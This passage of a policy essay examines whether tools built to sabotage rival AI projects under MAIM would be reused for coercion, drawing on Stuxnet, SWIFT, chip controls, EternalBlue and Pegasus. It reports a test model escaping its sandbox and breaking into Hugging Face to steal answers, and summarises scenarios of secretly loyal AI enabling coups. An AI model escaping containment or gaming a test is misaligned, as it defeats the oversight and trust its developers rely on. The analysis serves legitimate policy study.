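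Armed forces also use commercial data centers. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work. That silence would complicate coercion, because an attacker that cannot tell how badly it has hurt an army does not know how much more pressure to apply.

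The March strikes are strong evidence of dependence but little evidence about tools built for MAIM. Iran used ordinary weapons against ordinary cloud facilities, and nobody reported that it was trying to stop an AI project. The strikes were also retaliation, and Iran is not known to have offered to spare the data centers in return for a concession.

An Iranian threat came much closer to coercion. On April 7, Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned in a video that it would attack information technology it linked to Israel if American forces bombed Iran's power stations. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports that night-vision footage of Stargate, a $30 billion OpenAI data center project in the Emirates, accompanied the warning. Iran was threatening a major AI project to prevent bombing, an end unrelated to AI.

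This threat was easier to believe than one over tariffs would be, because Iran was already at war with the United States and had damaged data centers five weeks earlier. The demand was also simple. Washington only had to refrain from bombing Iranian infrastructure, and any government can understand a threat to retaliate in kind. Two things weakened the threat, however. Stargate was still under construction, so few people depended on it yet, and much of the damage would have fallen on the Emirates, which could not decide what the United States bombed. Although the threat failed, it shows that a government can see AI data centers as a means of coercion even without a race to superintelligence.

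The damage was also disputed. On April 2, Iran claimed to have damaged an Oracle data center in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates denied it. A coercer wants its victim to know what it can do, but the victim has strong reasons to tell the public that nothing happened.

### Deliberate reuse and accidents

A tool can also reach a new target without anyone sending it there. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. Instead of solving the test, the model escaped from its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

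The break-in was an accident on OpenAI's part. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or demanded anything from it, so this was not coercion in Schelling's sense. But it is in one respect better evidence of transferability than a simulation, because the model got into a real company's systems that its test had not asked it to attack. Hugging Face closed the two routes the model had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Altered files could have reached the many developers who download them.

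*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security tests that summer. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how easily a test can affect outside systems than of the models' ability to defeat strong defences.

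Deliberate reuse is different because a person chooses to use a tool for something other than its original purpose. In November 2026, the NCSC described attackers using software that directs AI agents to break into networks. Its makers had designed it for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability". The attackers did gain speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost.

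The red-teaming case supports the judgment that hacking tools work on many targets, since the attackers changed nothing else. But it involved widely available software, and a government's secret tools would be harder to obtain. The case is also not evidence that governments will use sabotage tools meant for AI projects against anyone else. Officials would have to decide to do that, and a model's performance doesn't show how restrained they would be.

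Accidents could still undermine a state's attempts at coercion. If a government promises to leave a rival's networks alone in exchange for a concession, and one of its AI agents then accidentally enters a hospital's network in the rival's country, the rival will think the promise was broken and raise its estimate of the chance of attack after yielding (r in the formula). If the intrusion happens before any demand, the rival may mistake it for a warning and respond as if it had been threatened. After the accidents of 2026, a government could also order an attack and believably claim that its model had escaped during a test.

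The response to the Hugging Face incident may create new ways to disable AI. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their AI systems. Such a switch could stop a model that had escaped from a test. The switch would work only on AI, but once banks and hospitals relied on the model, anyone who gained control of the switch could threaten them with it.

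## When tools built for one purpose were used for another

A tool may work on other targets even if no one chooses to use it on them. The best evidence about whether people will make that choice is how earlier tools were used. Some governments turned a tool on new targets or used it to back new demands. In other cases, outsiders stole or bought a tool and used it for purposes its makers had not approved. Only one of the main cases, the American export controls on AI chips, concerns AI.

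### New targets: Iran's centrifuges and power grid

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to slow Iran's enrichment of uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. It subtly altered how centrifuges at the Natanz plant spun and destroyed 1,000 of them, according to *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016). American intelligence agencies then planned a cruder attack on Fordo, an enrichment plant under a mountain, with a worm that would have burned out the electronics powering the centrifuges.

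In the same years, the American military prepared a much larger cyberattack called Nitro Zeus, which would have disabled Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. At its height, the planning involved thousands of people, who placed hidden software in Iranian networks. It may look as though a plan against a few nuclear plants had grown into one against a whole country.

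The chronology does not fit that reading well. Nitro Zeus had its roots in the Bush administration, and the military developed it alongside the sabotage of the nuclear sites. It was a war plan for use if diplomacy failed and fighting broke out, while the Fordo attack was a covert operation that the president could order in peacetime. White House officials thought there was a good chance that Israel would bomb Iran and draw the United States into the fighting. They wanted a broad plan because they feared the war would spread, and they would probably have wanted one even without Stuxnet. The two efforts did share people, since the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly helped build Stuxnet and its hackers also had to get into the networks for Nitro Zeus.

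The evidence that Nitro Zeus existed is fairly good. Participants described it to the makers of the documentary *Zero Days*, and New York Times reporters confirmed the outline in separate interviews, though the government declined to comment. It is less certain whether the plan would have worked. The planners admitted that their knowledge of Iran's networks was sketchy and warned that a power grid is easier to turn off than to restart. That would matter for coercion, because a state that had already caused a blackout could not promise to end it quickly if the victim gave in.

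The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear deal, but it has since used cyberattacks against the same kinds of target. Several American officials told The Record that the military disrupted an Iranian air defence system during the bombing of nuclear sites in June 2025 (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, 2026). When the war of 2026 began, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors (Defense One, *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran*, 2026). According to an analysis in Lawfare, cyber operations also helped cause a blackout during the American raid to capture Venezuela's president.

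As far as anyone has reported, these attacks did not reuse the software planted for Nitro Zeus. A former operator told Breaking Defense (2026) that hackers probably had not disabled Iran's air defences in 2026, partly because the United States had likely used up much of its access in 2019. If so, the military kept its skills and its willingness to use them, but had to keep finding new ways into its targets' systems. The reported attacks were brute force in Schelling's sense, meant to clear the way for bombers and soldiers. There is no public evidence that the United States threatened Iran or Venezuela with a blackout to win a concession.

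### New demands: bank messages

SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is a clearer case of a tool whose use widened. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a competitor's system. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that a government with legal authority over such a hub can watch its traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut somebody off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

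SWIFT's founders wanted faster and more secure payments, and for a long time the network resisted other uses. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made it hard to refuse again. In 2012 American pressure and a European Union ban forced it to disconnect Iranian banks over Iran's nuclear program.

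Iran's foreign minister made reconnection to SWIFT a top priority in the nuclear talks, and it became a key part of the 2015 deal. This looks like successful coercion, although Iran was also under many other sanctions and nobody can isolate the effect of the SWIFT cutoff. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions again over European objections. In 2022, Western governments had SWIFT disconnect several Russian banks because of the invasion of Ukraine.

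Each step had a serious justification, and none of the governments had to build anything new. But they needed legal authority over SWIFT, and Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if Europe had opposed it. European opposition did little to restrain the United States in 2018, but a state that sabotages foreign data centers would not face even that constraint, because hackers do not need legal authority over their target.

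### New demands: AI chips

The American controls on AI chips come closest to the subject of MAIM, because they were meant to slow a rival's AI. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced them in October 2022, it said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Some officials already had wider uses in mind. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of export controls, quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as calling such controls an asset "to impose costs on adversaries".

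In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the controls to the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future". Three months later, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two countries had held trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning magnets made from Chinese rare earths.

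The administration made a similar trade that November, using a control directed at AI to bargain for concessions that had nothing to do with AI. It suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Kharon (2025) reports that Bessent told Fox Business the suspension was "in return for" China suspending its new licensing system for rare earths. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists the rule's suspension in a package that also covers tariffs, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

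The evidence comes from named officials, but they contradicted one another. In June, Bessent had denied any quid pro quo, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that the controls were based on national security and foreign policy. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), two senior Democrats argued that either the administration was letting China have chips that endangered American security, or it had restricted them for leverage in the first place. Bessent also gave another explanation for the reversal, that Huawei already made an equivalent chip. *Back to the Future*, by the China research firm Rhodium Group, describes the reversal as an attempt to keep China dependent on American technology. Officials who were backing down also had a reason to present the reversal as a clever bargain.

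Washington may well have been backing down in the 2025 trade war. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and its controls on critical minerals helped force the American retreat, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, says that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable, and had "finally succeeded." So the target of a restriction can be the one that links it to other issues. A country whose AI projects were under threat might offer trade concessions in return for being left alone, and the threatening government would only have to accept.

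Such bargains can undermine a control's original purpose. Padilla expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own exports if the United States would trade its restrictions away. Trading them away could also greatly reduce the American lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that under a deal-making approach the United States would have three to five times as much computing power as Chinese firms by 2030. Under strict enforcement it would have five to seventeen times as much, depending mainly on how quickly China increased its own chip production. Under MAIM, a government that called off its threats against a rival's AI project in exchange for soybean purchases would similarly struggle to convince others that it had considered the project a danger to its survival.

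The controls later became more than a bargaining chip. In November 2026, days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting American AI chips in overseas data centers. China said this violated the two leaders' understandings, but soon extended its own suspension of some mineral controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing still "retains a re-escalation switch". Both governments now have restrictions that they describe as security measures and can also tighten or relax in a trade dispute.

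### Theft: EternalBlue

The NSA built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online, along with other tools taken from the agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, but many organizations had not installed it. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world, affecting FedEx, Renault and some 48 British hospitals and clinics. The American government assessed with a "very high level of confidence" that hackers working for North Korea were responsible, an official told Fortune (2017).

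NotPetya followed in June. The Hacker News (2017) reports that it spread partly through EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA tool, EternalRomance. BadRabbit used EternalRomance again that October. If the attributions are right, within three months of the leak both North Korea and Russia had used American tools in attacks that hurt civilians in many countries.

The stolen tools did enormous damage but gave their new users little leverage. Common estimates put WannaCry's damage at more than $8 billion across 150 countries. Estimates for NotPetya range from just over $1 billion to the White House's figure of about $10 billion, depending heavily on how one counts lost business. WannaCry's victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom, and NotPetya's ransom demand was a sham.

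Researchers could compare the published tools with the code used in the attacks, so the technical link is strong. The American government did not officially confirm the link at the time. Three days after WannaCry, Fortune reported that officials defended their handling of software flaws without saying whether the tool came from the NSA. The public evidence against North Korea is weaker than the evidence about the code, because part of the government's case is secret.

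A state could sincerely promise to use its hacking tools only against dangerous AI projects, but the promise would not bind anyone who stole them. A former NSA employee had worried that a target might discover EternalBlue and turn it against the United States, leaving the whole Defense Department vulnerable. A tool that could only corrupt the training of AI models would have been much less useful to North Korea.

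Power also became more dispersed, as the NSA lost much of its advantage while rivals and criminals gained one. Their advantage was slow to fade because Microsoft's fix protected only the machines whose owners installed it, and millions were still vulnerable at the end of 2018.

### Sale: Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that takes control of a phone and can read its messages or turn on its microphone. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells it to governments for fighting terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must license the exports. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to install it on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list of about 50,000. It found signs of infection or attempted infection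 on 37 of them, including some that belonged to journalists.

The forensic evidence is strong for the phones that Amnesty examined, but it does not show how many other phones NSO's customers attacked. NSO denied that the leaked list was a list of targets. Investigators usually had to infer the responsible government from the victim's identity and the pattern of attacks.

Customers didn't have to modify Pegasus to use it against reporters, because a reporter's phone works like a drug trafficker's. They defined crime or terrorism broadly, or ignored the restriction to those uses. NSO says it investigates misuse and has cut off customers, but it depends on its customers for income and can't easily see everything they do. A government that gave an ally tools for sabotaging AI projects would have similar difficulty controlling how the ally used them.

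The sales may also have given Israel diplomatic influence. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel in important United Nations votes after gaining access to Pegasus, though the timing does not prove that the access caused the shift. If it did, a state can gain leverage by sharing a dangerous tool as well as by threatening to use it. A state with a strong sabotage capacity might offer its allies access in exchange for support on unrelated matters, and threaten to withdraw it if they disagreed.

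### Capacities that kept to their purpose

Israel's attacks on nuclear reactors seem to be good examples of restraint. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq make nuclear weapons. In September 2007 they destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded was very likely a reactor. Neither attack came with demands about borders or trade.

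These attacks provide little evidence about whether a specialized capacity stays specialized, because Israel did not build its air force to destroy reactors. It used the same general-purpose force in Lebanon in 1982 and to bomb the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunis in 1985. The attacks were also brute force, and Israel could not threaten a destroyed reactor again in a later dispute. After the first attack, Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let its enemies develop weapons of mass destruction. Israel applied that policy to Syria in 2007 and to Iran in 2025, extending it to more countries without changing its purpose. The attacks do show that a government can use force preventively without adding unrelated demands.

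Stuxnet, despite its escape, is a better example. Before doing any damage, it checked whether it had reached industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz. It spread to tens of thousands of other computers but, as far as is known, did not damage the machinery attached to them. The code it used to break into computers was less specialized. That code exploited several Windows flaws, at least one of which criminals went on using for years afterwards.

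The United States held back longest with the internet. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the companies and physical connections on which other countries depend are in the United States, and that the US government had a contract with the body that manages internet addresses. Yet from the 1990s to the 2010s, it largely refrained from cutting other countries off. Officials believed that an open internet would spread democracy and benefit American companies, and they could hardly ask other governments not to interfere while doing so themselves. They also had few legal ways to make technology companies cooperate. In 2009 an official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during protests in Iran. The request caused controversy, and no administration publicly made another like it.

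This restraint had limits, because the NSA used America's position to collect an enormous amount of other countries' communications. Still, the United States could have cut countries off and mostly chose not to, which makes this the best of the three cases. Some of the reasons for holding back would not apply to AI sabotage. For example, American companies earned money from an open internet and would have lost foreign customers if the government had abused it, but a secret sabotage unit has no such customers.

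### What the known cases can show

People mostly hear about a secret capability when something dramatic happens to it. EternalBlue, for example, is famous because it leaked. Known cases can therefore overstate how often tools are used beyond their original purpose. Suppose that governments built 100 tools for narrow purposes and used ten of them for something else. If the public learned about nine of those ten but only three of the other 90, nine of the 12 known cases, or 75 percent, would involve wider use, although the true rate was 10 percent.

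Secrecy can also hide wider use. The world learned of Nitro Zeus only because some participants talked. The famous cases therefore can't establish how often tools are reused, and we can't even be sure whether they make reuse look more or less common than it is. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of capacities drawn up when governments built them, and would have to follow each one whether or not anything happened. Farrell and Newman reduced the problem somewhat by including the internet alongside SWIFT, but they still call their case studies only a "plausibility probe".

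EternalBlue shows that rivals can steal a state's hacking tools and use them in ways that do great harm to civilians. Pegasus shows that a licence and a stated purpose may not control how a buyer uses a tool. SWIFT and the chip controls show that governments will sometimes use an instrument justified by one security problem to bargain over others. None of the public cases includes all the steps that worry MAIM's critics, in which a state builds a means of sabotage for one purpose and then threatens to use it to win an unrelated concession.

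The chip controls are about AI, but withholding chips differs from sabotaging a data center. A minister can openly offer an export licence at trade talks and suspend a restriction with a signature. Offering to remove hidden software from a rival's data centers would reveal that it was there, and the rival could not check that all of it was gone. Officials would therefore probably find sabotage harder to use in ordinary bargaining, even if they were just as willing to try.

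Theft may become a larger danger as AI does more of the hacking. EternalBlue exploited a particular flaw, which Microsoft could repair. Someone who stole an AI model that finds flaws by itself could keep looking for new ones after each repair.

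## Who would hold the capacity

American officials could trade AI chips for rare-earth magnets in 2025 because their own government controlled the export licences. How far anyone could bargain with sabotage tools would also depend on who controlled them, and the proposals differ considerably on who that should be. The table covers five plausible kinds of holder, and its entries are inferences.

| Holder | Whom it could coerce | Who inside could refuse | Who could answer back |
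|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber and intelligence agencies | Weaker states most easily, and opponents at home if the law fails | The head of government, agency lawyers, a few legislators | Agencies of similar strength |
| An AI company | Competitors and customers, but few governments | Directors, engineers, whistleblowers | Its own government |
| One dominant state or coalition | Almost anyone | Its own courts and legislature, and allies it needs | Hardly anyone |
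| An international body | States that need its permits or its computing power | Members with a veto | Great powers, by leaving or ignoring it |
| Several states acting jointly | Outsiders, and members in the minority | Members whose votes the group needs | A rival group of states |

### Government agencies

Cyber commands and intelligence agencies are the most likely holders, since breaking into foreign networks is already their job. Their main restraint is the chain of command, which would probably stop a team of hackers who decided on their own to extort money from a foreign bank. But it offers no protection against orders from the top, which is where a threat to disable data centers over a tariff would come from. Only the agency's lawyers, a few ministers and the legislators cleared to know about the plan could object.

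In the United States, these agencies are gaining influence over AI. *Locked Down*, a mid-2026 essay by Leicht, describes an executive order that has the NSA define which models fall under the national security authorities. The government would also have about four weeks to examine a new model before its release. Officials plan to classify the list of designated models. Leicht expects secrecy to lead to more secrecy, because agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide, and nobody outside can check. He does not discuss sabotage, but the same secrecy would surround it and keep legislators from objecting to threats they didn't know about.

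In October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", using "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, and it will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations. Clayton leads it. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

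Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and the announced remit does not mention sabotage. The task force's members include the head of intelligence, a senior Pentagon official, and Bessent, who has described AI chip controls as leverage in trade talks. An administration that wanted to tie a threat against foreign data centers to a trade demand would probably need all three. But they could have met without a task force, so the announcement by itself changes little.

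### AI companies

The agencies increasingly depend on models that private companies build. Judging by AISI's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have the best models for hacking, and OpenAI rates both of its Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. The companies add safeguards that prevent ordinary customers from using the models' full hacking ability. Only company staff, selected testers and perhaps some government agencies can use the models without these safeguards.

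The US government has a growing say in who else gets access. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program, and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 models for a while. They also once used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. He says no law gave them formal authority over releases, but he thinks no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking.

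A company therefore seems unlikely to use the capacity for its own ends for long. It might frighten competitors, which was Critch's concern, or threaten to cut off a small country whose hospitals ran on its models. But a government that can take a company's main product off the market probably wouldn't let it keep making such threats on its own.

Engineers at a company can refuse to build a tool, resign, or talk to the press. Outsiders can sometimes examine what a company did, too. After the Hugging Face break-in, two research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

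A company's refusal matters less if the government can go to another supplier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. A presidential memorandum in June gave agencies 120 days to update their procurement so they could quickly adopt models from several vendors, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Having several suppliers prevents any one company from exploiting the government's dependence on it. It also means that if one of the eight refused to help with an attack meant for extortion, the government could ask the other seven.

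The companies' lead may also be short. Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the leading Chinese models, and that users can train the safeguards out of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who drafted the treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up and the next closest actor a couple of years. If the six-month estimate still holds and applies to hacking, a model as capable as the ones AISI tested in late 2026 could be free to download by mid-2027. Many more governments and criminal groups would then have part of the capacity, though they would lack large agencies' intelligence on targets and long-standing access.

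### Insiders and domestic opponents

A few people inside a government or company might also take the capacity for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to obey and civil servants to work, and any of them could refuse.

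Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into a system that passes its security tests and later sides with the plotters. Or a handful of people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human expert at things like hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

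A disabling capacity would be most useful to plotters with exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to hack and take control of a military's autonomous weapons, and they might not need many of them. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Tools for sabotaging AI projects could help plotters hold off those forces, although this is an inference. If the army, the police and the television stations all relied on AI, plotters who could shut down every model except their own might prevent most of the state from reacting in time. Afterwards they could keep their access exclusive by disabling any project that began to catch up.

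An elected government could use the same tools more gradually. Forethought warns that loyal AI systems in government could assist with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of political opponents, and that this could lead to a coup by the executive. A government able to disable foreign data centers could presumably also disable the systems an opposition party uses to campaign, or threaten a domestic AI company until it hands over a critic's messages. Domestic victims are easier to coerce than foreign ones because they have no missiles and can't easily move out of reach. The government also has legal powers over them already, so it may not need to hack their systems.

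In April 2025, Forethought wrote about AI far more capable than any that existed then. AI's hacking ability has advanced quickly since. The danger from loyal or secretly loyal AI also depends on governments and armies handing over much of their work to it. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies are a step in that direction, but using AI software on a classified network is still far from fielding an army of robots.

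Forethought recommends that AI companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group controls them alone. Sharing sabotage tools this way would make them easier to steal, as happened with the NSA's EternalBlue, because each additional holder is another possible source of theft. A government could partly avoid this problem by dividing the authority instead of the tools, for example by requiring two separate agencies to approve any attack. That would fit Forethought's recommendation that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Requiring two approvals would not help if the head of government had appointed both agency chiefs and could dismiss them.

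A coup would matter most in a dominant state. Forethought thinks that if AI gave one country extreme superiority, whoever seized power there could effectively control the rest of the world. This adds to Carlsmith's reasons for worrying about a single enforcer, even a democratic one. Other countries might accept limits on their AI because they trusted the enforcer's courts and legislature to restrain it, and then find that a coup had removed both. By then they would have no advanced AI of their own to resist with.

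### Countries without a matching threat

The United States and China can each seriously damage the other's AI projects and much else, so each has a reason to be careful about what it demands of the other. That reason does not apply to what they demand of countries such as Chile or Kenya.

In the invented examples given earlier, fear of retaliation cut the value of a threat from 25 to 5, so the same tool could be worth five times as much against a country that can't retaliate. A superpower that built sabotage tools to deter its main rival might find them most useful for coercing other countries.

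MAIM offers these countries little. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, describes how deterrence "constrains the intent of superpowers" and nonproliferation measures keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A medium-sized country with a few data centers falls into neither group. Deterrence between the superpowers would give it the real benefit of protection from a world run by one of them, but either could still threaten it.

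Many third countries rent their AI from American companies, so the United States could coerce them without sabotage by telling those companies to stop serving them, much as it made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Hosting an American data center gives a country some protection, because the United States is unlikely to wreck it. But it also exposes the country to threats from others. Iran threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates over a decision that only the United States could make.

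A few smaller powers can resist such coercion. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so threatening it could interrupt the supply on which both superpowers rely. Others can seek one superpower's protection against the other, though this works only as long as the two disagree. Open-weight hacking models may eventually give poorer countries some ability to retaliate. A small country might manage to damage an American data center, but the models would do less to help it withstand the response.

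### States weak in AI but strong in sabotage

Russia has skilled military hackers, missiles and a large nuclear arsenal, but no AI project close to the frontier. A threat to wreck its AI would not frighten it much, yet it could threaten some of the most valuable data centers in the world. Deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore not mutual in Russia's case. A state that wanted to deter Russian sabotage would have to threaten Russia's power stations, banks or oil exports, which means starting at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder. The same problem applies to North Korea, which has even less AI to lose.

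Russia might also be more tempted than China to attach unrelated demands. Unlike China, it has little AI work that it could offer to restrain in return for American restraint, so it would have to offer something else. It would also gain little from a slowdown, so it might ask for relief from sanctions instead. Nobody has reported such a demand. Russia's poor results in Ukraine also raise doubts about whether it could carry out a precise pressure campaign against better-defended targets.

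The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal for shared control of the world's AI computing power, describes a much worse scenario. In it, the United States is on the way to lasting dominance and will not show others how it uses its computing power. Russia begins with limited escalation to test American intentions, moves on to conventional missile salvos against AI infrastructure, and finally uses small numbers of nuclear weapons. At first it wants credible security assurances, which could extend far beyond AI, to missile defences or troop deployments, for example. The proposal describes how a frightened state might reason but doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is, and other nuclear powers would have strong reasons to prevent it. Still, the scenario suggests that a state without much AI could hold a dangerous form of the capacity.

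### A treaty run by two states

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would halt the AI race by banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training), slightly less than some models near the frontier used in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval. A technical body would manage the details under an Executive Council, which would at first have two members, the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

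Member states could enforce the treaty as well as the Council. Any member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The target need not have signed the treaty, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements.

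*An International Agreement* addresses wider use much more directly than MAIM does. It permits Protective Actions only to prevent superintelligence, never as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives." The attacking state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This statement provides what Schelling calls an assurance, because it tells the victim exactly what would end the attack. A government that attacked data centers because of a tariff would have to lie publicly about its reasons and then defend the lie when the Council reviewed the attack.

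The Council's voting rule weakens that review when the attacker is the United States or China, its two strongest members. A finding against an attack by either country would need that country's agreement, because members do not have to stand aside when the Council judges their conduct. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site also needs consensus, so either government could block one in its own buildings. The rules on publication and review cover only actions, so a state that got what it wanted by privately threatening an attack would never have to publish a statement.

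The treaty would probably constrain most countries through permits long before anyone attacked them. Each monitored training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can withhold it or demand changes. The technical body passes everything it learns to both governments. The two Council members can also amend the treaty without the consent of other members. A country that stays out may not own or operate large clusters of AI chips. One that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters, and members may still attack it later if it pursues superintelligence.

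Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a medium-sized model during a trade dispute with the United States. American inspectors could delay the company by requesting documents and changes. In a world of rival superpowers, Brazil might have turned to China for help, but under the draft, Chinese approval would not be enough.

Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. An agreement that lacked either country would fail, and a small Council can act quickly. They leave room for other states with significant power or special leverage over AI to join the Council. They also admit that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, since without a halt perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of a halt, but it doesn't show that two governments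 should run it, since they might not be much more accountable to a country like Brazil than ten executives would be.

### Power split between a body and its members

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy relies much less on agreement between great powers. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would concentrate most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few monitored sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. Both the organization and its member states could enforce the rules.

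If a state broke the rules, the organization could cut off its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models and, in the most serious cases, to computing power in general. Harsher steps would need broader support. The members would also hold remote off-switches over the hardware, which a large enough share of them could use without the organization's consent. The proposal's illustrative threshold is about 30 percent, though it could be higher than 50. As a last resort, a state with the means could strike a facility on its own authority, even if someone had captured the organization.

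With forty members and a 30 percent threshold, twelve states could switch off a project, and its defenders would need twenty-nine to withhold their support. In the treaty draft, a single American or Chinese vote can stop the Council from acting. The 30 percent threshold makes it much harder for a great power to shield its own project. It also gives small countries a threat of their own, which they lack under both MAIM and the treaty draft.

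But any twelve countries could make that threat. According to the proposal, the threshold is high enough to prevent abuse by a handful of states. That seems optimistic, because governments already form blocs and trade votes on unrelated matters. Twelve indebted countries could threaten to switch off the computing power a large creditor depended on unless it forgave their loans. Raising the threshold would make this harder, but it would also make a dangerous project easier to protect. Requiring evidence of danger before each vote might help more, if someone outside the bloc judged it.

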